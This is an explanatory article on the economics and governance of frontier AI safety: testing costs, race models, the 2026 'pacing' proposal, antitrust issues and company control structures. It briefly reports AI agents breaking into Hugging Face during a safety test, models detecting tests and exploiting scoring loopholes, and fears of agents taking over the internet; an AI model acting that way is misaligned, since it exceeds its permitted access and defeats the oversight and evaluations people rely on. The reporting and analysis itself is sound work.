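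External testing takes up the testers' time more than the developer's money. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. So did three specialist organisations: Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any tester before release was between two and three weeks, and Google reported the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

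Reviews take longer when they examine risks inside AI companies as well as the abilities of a single model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a guide from METR, lists two such risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October.

### Safeguards and monitoring after release

After releasing a model with safeguards, a developer has to monitor how people and agents use it. OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents with a frontier-class model, set to its highest level of reasoning, that reads each agent's full history and reports suspicious actions. This kind of monitoring uses computing power for every conversation, so its cost rises with use.

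Companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one that defeated GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Google pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws, and Meta up to $30,000 for privacy and security flaws in its AI. xAI's programme pays for ordinary security bugs but not for problems with the model's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. A startup could afford a few prizes of this size, but it would also need staff to check the reports and fix the flaws.

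### The advantage of size

Suppose a developer employs 100 people on safety testing at $300,000 each, and spends another $10 million on computing power and $10 million on experts, trials and outside testers. This hypothetical programme is substantial and costs $50 million a year.

Most of that cost is fixed. The developer needs the same biology questions and experts whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Only the cost of monitoring and handling complaints grows with use. Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the programme would cost it a tiny share of its revenue.

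| Yearly revenue | Share needed for a $50 million programme |
|---|---|
| $68 billion | 0.07% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $100 million | 50% |

The $50 million programme is also small compared with Anthropic's computing costs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or $50 million about every eleven hours. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company also had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the programme more than 2,000 times.

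A startup with $100 million in revenue could pay for a year of safety testing with investors' money, but it might have to choose between that and training its next model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. The resources claim is therefore right that testing takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget, though Anthropic now has this advantage as well as Alphabet.

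### What companies disclose about staff and spending

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on AI safety. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no staff numbers. The table shows what the companies disclosed about their safety staff and outside testing of their flagship models.

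| Company | Technical safety staff | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No figure | At least three organisations, two to three weeks at most |
| Meta | No figure | Eight organisations, duration not given |
| OpenAI | No figure | At least five organisations, two to three weeks at most |
| Anthropic | No figure | UK AI Security Institute, duration not given |
| Z.ai | 10 or more | None |
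| xAI | No survey response | Not specified |
| Mistral | No survey response | No public mention |
| DeepSeek | No survey response | No public mention |
| Alibaba | No survey response | No public mention |

The Index doesn't cover Microsoft, and there is no comparable figure for its technical safety staff. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The number of organisations also doesn't measure the quality of testing, since some of the eight counted for Meta advised on biological risks rather than testing the model.

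None of the eight developers discussed here (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek) has published a yearly safety budget that outsiders could compare with another company's. OpenAI's survey response mentions $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health, and a plan by its non-profit foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience to AI as one focus. Neither figure shows what OpenAI spends on testing its own models.

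Outsiders can't calculate the share of computing power that goes to safety either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time, measured in electrical power. That total doesn't show how much went to safety work. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs use only some of them.

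*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety research. Such a rule would force companies to measure that share, though they could still argue about what counts as safety. Increasing the share might improve safety relatively little, because much safety progress may not depend on dedicated computing power. In that case, slowing the development of new capabilities would give that progress more time.

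Publication counts are a rough substitute for spending figures. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. This method would miss any safety work that companies choose not to publish, and it counts a five-page post the same as a year-long project.

### What smaller companies can share or do cheaply

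A small developer can rely on others for some of its safety testing. OpenAI reported no financial ties to the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or METR, although it gives outside testers free use of its models. A startup that could get the same help would have access to specialists it couldn't afford to employ. Developers can also split the cost of a trial, as the Frontier Model Forum's members did for Panoplia's trial.

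Shared evaluators have limited capacity, however. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. If OpenAI has to wait, a startup with a less capable model may never be evaluated. Public funding could expand these organisations, which would help small developers more than large ones.

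Sharing results would save money too. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test because the others published only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has created a common format for detailed results so people can reuse them. Sharing works best for tests of ordinary abilities, since publishing a full record of a model's help with a biological weapon would be dangerous.

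Developers behind the frontier also benefit from falling prices. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls nine-fold to 900-fold a year. At the slowest of those rates, a set of tests that cost $40,000 to run on last year's leading model would cost about $4,400 on a model that matches it today. But dangerous abilities also become cheaper to use at the same rate.

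Some precautions need no outside testers. A developer could, for example, remove cyberattack material from a model's training data so that it learns less about hacking. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training. Anthropic still judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

Removing the data would make particular sense for a developer that releases its model's weights, because people who download the model can disable the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing. To get knowledge the model never learned, however, they would have to teach it the missing material themselves, so the precaution would make misuse harder without preventing it. The developer would also have to test how much hacking skill the model retained.

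### When money is not the limit

Lack of money may not be the main obstacle to safety testing, because some rich companies don't report tests for dangerous capabilities. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did report many more tests than the other five companies in the Index, which fits the claim that resources matter. But Alibaba is also a rich incumbent, and the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability tests in its public material on Qwen 3.5 Max. The institute found none for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3 either. Alibaba may run such tests without publishing them.

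The four companies that report the most also leave out checks they could afford. None of them mentioned an independent review of its dangerous-capability evaluations, in which outside experts check the methods and conclusions. Outside testers finished testing Meta's Muse Spark before the company's staff began using it widely, but at OpenAI they finished only after broad internal use of GPT-5.5 had begun. The order matters because a capable model can cause harm while it is being used inside a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

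A rich developer could also easily relax the limits on testers' access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies give them access voluntarily. He thought this led to short deadlines and usage limits. A developer that spends billions on computing power could give five testers as much as they need, but it might then learn something that delayed a release.

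More money can't solve every technical problem in safety testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. A company could pay for a thousand more test runs and learn little if the model behaves differently after release. It would need better methods, which take research talent and time to find.

Delay is the one major cost of testing that doesn't shrink relative to revenue as a company grows. Suppose a new model would increase a company's sales by 10%, and two more weeks of testing would lose it two weeks of those extra sales. A company with $68 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $260 million, five times the cost of the $50 million programme. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue would lose about $385,000. Both losses are about 0.4% of a year's revenue.

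## How the number of rivals changes safety effort

How much a company loses from a two-week delay also depends on what competitors do in those two weeks. A company with no close rival loses some early sales, but one with close rivals may lose its lead and the customers who switch to whichever model is best. Supporters of the concentration claim therefore expect a market with fewer developers to be safer. Formal models partly support this, but the result also depends on how much each company minds losing, what it knows about its rivals, and who suffers when an AI model fails.

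### A race in which precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. At a level of 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

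A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", and it measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution would make up for the largest possible gap in skill. Suppose also that *e* is 0.5 and that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.005*s* to the team's expected payoff. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by 0.01 divided by the number of teams.

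With two teams, the cost is 0.005. The gain is smaller than this at every safety level below 1, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning anyway, so the cost falls to 0.002. Cutting safety now pays until *s* has fallen to 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. In general, with *n* teams,

*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

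A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it has little reason to worry about how dangerous its AI would be if it did. Teams could reach the same low level of precaution without calculating any of this in advance, if each cut its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

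| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

In this model, development is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill. When every team knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it leads the next team by 0.3, for example, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to go below 0.3, which would leave it with less than a 30% chance of success. The second team values the leader's success half as much as its own, so letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, and it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake. Adding teams reduces safety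 further because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. Their average gap is a third of the range of skill with two teams and a sixth with five.

AI developers publish test scores and sell their models to almost anyone, including one another's staff. The real market is therefore probably closest to the table's last column, where even two teams run a large risk.

More teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak ones take the most risk, but they are less likely to win against a large field. With μ at 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, then rises to 17% with ten.

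How much the teams mind losing (their enmity, *e*) can matter more than how many there are. If nobody knows any team's skill and μ is 1, two teams with *e* at 1 run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams with *e* at 0.2 choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. Owning part of a rival might also help. Google, which owns part of Anthropic, would share in the profits if Anthropic won.

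The percentages illustrate only the direction of each factor's effect. The model has one race with one finish, while real developers release new models every few months and can correct some mistakes. In the model, a disaster is also equally bad for every team, but a judgment-proof company might treat it as little worse than bankruptcy and take more risk. The teams have no budgets or older businesses, so the model can't show whether incumbents are more careful than startups.

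### Safety that customers will pay for

In the race model, a team gains nothing commercially by being careful. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied a market where buyers value safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to want a safer model.

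Tsoy assumes that the companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safe.
2. The provider negotiates an access fee with each business separately.
3. Each business decides how much safety work to add, for example by training the model further on its own data.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

At each step, the companies maximise their profits, taking earlier decisions as given. Each business has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. If the provider does more, the businesses do less, but the total never falls.

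Competition makes the businesses aim for more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from the switch. The size of the effect depends on how many businesses there are and how similar their products are. Suppose the products are partly interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing businesses aim for about 15% more safety data than they would if they maximised their joint profit. Ten businesses aim for twice as much as they would jointly.

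Each business invests less in safety data as the number of competitors grows. With the same figures, each of the ten businesses aims for about a third less safety data than each of the two, because competition leaves it with lower sales and profits. Competing businesses still invest more than a cartel of the same businesses would.

The provider's safety work helps every business that uses its model, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. If it has equal bargaining power with each business, charges a flat subscription, and must produce four times as much general safety data to replace twice as much of a business's own data, it invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the businesses still do some safety work themselves. The businesses would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but they negotiate one at a time,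 and Tsoy finds that they don't end up making the necessary payment. A provider with more customers invests more because each of them benefits from the same improvement, so a market leader has a reason to be careful whether it is Alphabet or Anthropic.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, such as bad advice or offensive replies, but not catastrophes. The main model has only one provider, so it doesn't describe competition between OpenAI and Google. When Tsoy finds that businesses invest more than is best for industry profit, the comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to the public. The businesses could still be investing too little for everyone else.

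Tsoy's conclusions differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues largely because the harms they consider fall on different people. An agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, because wrong answers cost it money. It won't pay much extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger start an epidemic, because people who hadn't paid would be just as safe. Stronger competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while increasing the risk of a catastrophe.

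Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also reward work on catastrophic risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" for talent. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and the approach would work best for practices that job candidates can see. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on others when it leads, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

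### Whether protection makes a company careless

Critics of concentration argue that companies with no fear of competitors take more risks, because their customers can't leave after a failure. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian startup Cohere, gave two examples from other industries in a September 2026 essay. In 1975 the American financial regulator recognised three credit rating agencies for use in its rules but didn't publish how another could qualify, and about 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies later gave top ratings to securities based on risky mortgages, which nearly brought down the world economy. Gomez's other example is a 1985 European exemption from competition law, which carmakers obtained by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

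The rating agencies show that a regulator can protect a few companies without making them careful. They are weaker evidence that more competition would have helped. As Gomez notes, the agencies were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another, so additional agencies might have competed by offering more generous ratings. The carmakers' case mainly shows that established companies can use safety as an argument for keeping competitors out.

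Google's history with chatbots points the other way, since weak competition in search gave the company time to be cautious until ChatGPT appeared.

### Promises to pause

If competition weakens precautions, companies should find it hard to keep promises that put them at a disadvantage to rivals who haven't made them. The greatest disadvantage comes from promising to stop developing a model that becomes too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments of this kind, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

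Some safety frameworks make a company's precautions depend on its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

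There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions. If a rival already sells a model that gives real help with biological weapons, a second company protects few people by holding back a similar one. It may also lose money and influence it could have used to improve safety elsewhere. But the company that wants to release its model also decides whether the rival's safeguards are good enough.

The race model can show the effect of a conditional promise. With five teams who don't know one another's skill, μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, each team can expect a payoff of 0.6 if they all promise complete safety and keep the promise, and only 0.24 if they race. But while the other four keep the promise, one team can raise its payoff to about 0.62 by cutting its safety level to 0.85.

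If the other four still kept their promise, the probability of disaster would be only about 5%. If they responded with cuts of their own, and each cut led to another, all five would end up back at 0.4 and the probability would be 60%. Most of the danger would then come from the responses to the first cut. But a team that expected those responses might not make the first cut, since it would lose far more from a full race than the 0.02 it hoped to gain. A conditional promise is therefore most useful when rivals can quickly see who has broken it.

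The four companies in the reviewers' finding are two incumbents, Alphabet and Meta, and two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta have older businesses that would pay their bills during a long pause, yet the reviewers put them in the same group as two companies that depend almost entirely on AI. This is evidence against the incumbency claim for pausing, the most expensive precaution, and it fits the view that rivalry affects both kinds of company.

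The finding has some limits. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. The list also partly reflects which companies had promised to pause, since only they could weaken such a promise.

### A proposal to slow down together

Many people inside the leading companies accept that competition is stopping them from slowing down. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, more than 1,100 people have argued in a signed statement that no company or country can slow down alone under competitive pressure. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of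 AI.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

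The plan has three parts, and Amodei didn't insist on a strict order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- **Coordination among democracies:** frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
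- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

By "pacing", Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't require stopping all training or technical progress. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

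Embedded evaluators would help in the five-team example, where one team gains slightly by secretly cutting its precautions. If evaluators discover the cut early, the team gains less from it and its rivals don't have to guess what it is doing. However, evaluators might intensify the race if they reveal how close a rival is to its next model. In the model of the race, teams that know each other's skill are usually less careful than teams that know nothing. An evaluator could therefore do more good by reporting on a company's precautions than on its capabilities.

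OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded within a day. He agreed about the need to pace, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). His promise covered the evaluators but not any particular limit on speed. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but those words did not commit his company to anything.

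### The antitrust waiver

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to release better models more slowly might count as an illegal limit on what they sell. Felstead (2026) had raised this problem in June, after Anthropic's research institute suggested that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because each company can admit them on its own. A shared limit on progress would require an agreement, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let rivals discuss safety. Constantin notes that the government would only have to allow the discussions, not take part in them.

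Even with an American waiver, a company that followed an American agreement could still face a European investigation. According to Constantin, the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, it has offered similar assurance for standards that competitors write together only when those standards cover environmental sustainability.

Companies may need an antitrust waiver for less of their joint safety work than the debate suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes to such work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The legal risk presumably depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent resembles the technical standards that competitors write in many industries. If companies promise each other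 not to release a stronger model before March, that looks much more like a cartel limiting supply, even if their motive is safety.

In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One position it offered them was that companies need no exemption because existing principles can already identify genuine, narrow cooperation.

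Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September in *Buist v. Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get less for their money if the companies held back improvements.

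The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement. Publicly calling for the industry to slow down isn't the same as promising a rival to do so, and American courts generally don't accept similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. But even a weak case could discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise it not to discuss safety with competitors. The defendants are two startups, an incumbent and a former startup that now belongs to SpaceX, so both old and new companies face the legal risk.

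### Who would benefit from an agreement

Gomez's essay responds to this proposal. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls this arrangement a "cartel" and wants the standards to be based on evidence.

Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cohere could gain or lose from it. If only the leading companies slowed down, Cohere would have more time to catch up. If they also wrote safety standards that everyone had to meet, Cohere might have to pay for tests designed around the risks and budgets of much larger companies. A testing programme that Anthropic could easily afford might cost a small company half its revenue. Smaller companies are therefore in more danger from the leading companies' control over standards than from the slowdown itself.

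Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they still propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until Washington provides better leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in an agreement that preserves everyone's position.

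Officials were sceptical as well. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption". Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Permission to discuss safety tests would give companies much less opportunity to fix prices or exclude rivals than general immunity for a coordinated slowdown.

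A small group of companies can negotiate an agreement and check on its members more easily than a large group can, but these critics are right that it can also use the agreement to raise prices, protect its lead or postpone improvements that customers want. A government could reduce that danger, and the need to trust the companies, by attending the talks, publishing what the companies agree, setting an expiry date and excluding prices from the discussion.

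An agreement among the American leaders would also leave out developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the leaders slowed down and these companies didn't, they could close the gap, and each American company would be under growing pressure to leave the agreement. The five-team calculation suggests that one less careful outsider adds a limited risk as long as the others stay careful. But it assumes that the outsider is no more skilled than the others on average and that the others are willing to lose to it. Amodei isn't willing to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he combines pacing with export controls on China.

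### From a private agreement to a law

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a more general mechanism for pacing the frontier. A law binding every US developer would make a private agreement between them less necessary. It would also answer part of Karpf's objection, because elected officials rather than the leading companies would set the pace.

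Parts of the original plan were already under way. Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House agreement on "super intelligence" had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was running a 14-day version of the proposed speed limit internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI also still supports pacing.

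A legal limit on speed was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. Parekh expects the argument over it to continue into 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Lawmakers would also have to decide what to limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has yet established what pacing means in practice or how a government would enforce it. A minimum interval between releases would be easy to check, but a company could keep improving its models internally and use them to build better ones. A limit on research done by AI would address this more directly, but inspectors would need access inside the company to enforce it.

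## How investors and owners shape safety decisions

Until a law limits the pace of AI development, the people who control each company decide whether to delay a model. Their decision depends partly on how they make money from AI. A fund with stakes in fifty startups, a cloud provider that rents out chips and a founder with all their wealth in one company have different reasons to hurry or wait.

### What different owners gain from speed

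Venture funds buy stakes in many young companies, expect most of them to fail, and rely on a few very large wins. Suppose a fund has put $100 million into an AI startup that must choose between two plans. The careful plan is certain to double the investment. The fast plan has a 20% chance of multiplying it by 20, and otherwise the company fails. On average, the fast plan is worth $400 million to the fund and the careful plan $200 million. A fund with many other investments can choose the plan with the higher average, while a founder with only one company might prefer the certain gain.

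The fund would make the same choice even if some of the failures came from accidents that harmed the public, because it would lose its $100 million in any failure. Like a judgment-proof firm, it can't lose more than it has at stake.

Venture investors influence a company through board seats, contractual rights and their willingness to fund it again. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, one group of investors elected one of its seven directors. If this director didn't approve certain new share issues, rules protecting investors from dilution took effect (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That gave investors leverage over Anthropic's finances, but not directly over its models.

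A cloud company that invests in a startup also rents it computing power. If the startup has minimum spending commitments, as Anthropic does, it owes the same amount when it delays a release but has less revenue to pay with. The cloud company therefore puts pressure on the startup to avoid delays, even if it never comments on a release.

Public shareholders can sell their shares within seconds, so they influence a company mainly through its share price. When the price falls, raising money becomes more expensive for the company, and staff who hold shares lose part of their pay. A founder who controls most of the votes can ignore these pressures for a while. That founder can delay a model against investors' wishes or release one against the advice of the company's safety staff.

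A parent company with profits from elsewhere can fund an AI laboratory through a long delay. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, enough to support Google DeepMind without any AI sales, though the same profits could also fund a race against competitors. A non-profit or trust has no shareholders to enrich, so it should find it easier to accept a loss for safety, if managers, staff and suppliers respect its decision.

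The five developers in the table combine these kinds of control in different ways.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Body with special safety duties | Main income besides AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors, and the founders can normally elect the rest | The trust and a board committee | None |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | A committee that can halt a release | None |
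| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of Alphabet's votes | Internal review councils | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Internal reviewers | Advertising |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes | None known | Rocket launches, satellite internet |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows them to give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

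Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to strengthen its public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board.

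The trustees can't order Anthropic to withdraw a model. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release that managers wanted, the trustees would have to learn of it in time and then persuade the directors they had chosen to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy helped the trustees learn of releases in time by requiring managers to share their reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards with the trust before going ahead.

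The trust didn't have a working majority in early October 2026. It could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was entitled to break most ties.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have a separate source of power, a jointly owned share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider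 to take over the board quickly.

In 2024, critics worried that investors could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. After reading the October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so the trust now seems better protected from them than from Anthropic's founders and staff.

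The trust's influence also depends on whom it appoints. In October its four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. These two have experience of regulated industries and government, but would presumably rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to judge technical risks.

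There is no public record of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust stopping a release, though the company's managers have held models back themselves. They finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, and in April 2026 they limited access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws. These cases show that managers can choose to delay or limit a release, but they don't show that the trust could make them do so.

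### OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

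The board had full legal authority over OpenAI, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could supply them with computing power. The employees also had money at stake because they had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The dispute wasn't about stopping a particular model, but Helen Toner, a director who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which suggests it would have struggled to stop a model's release.

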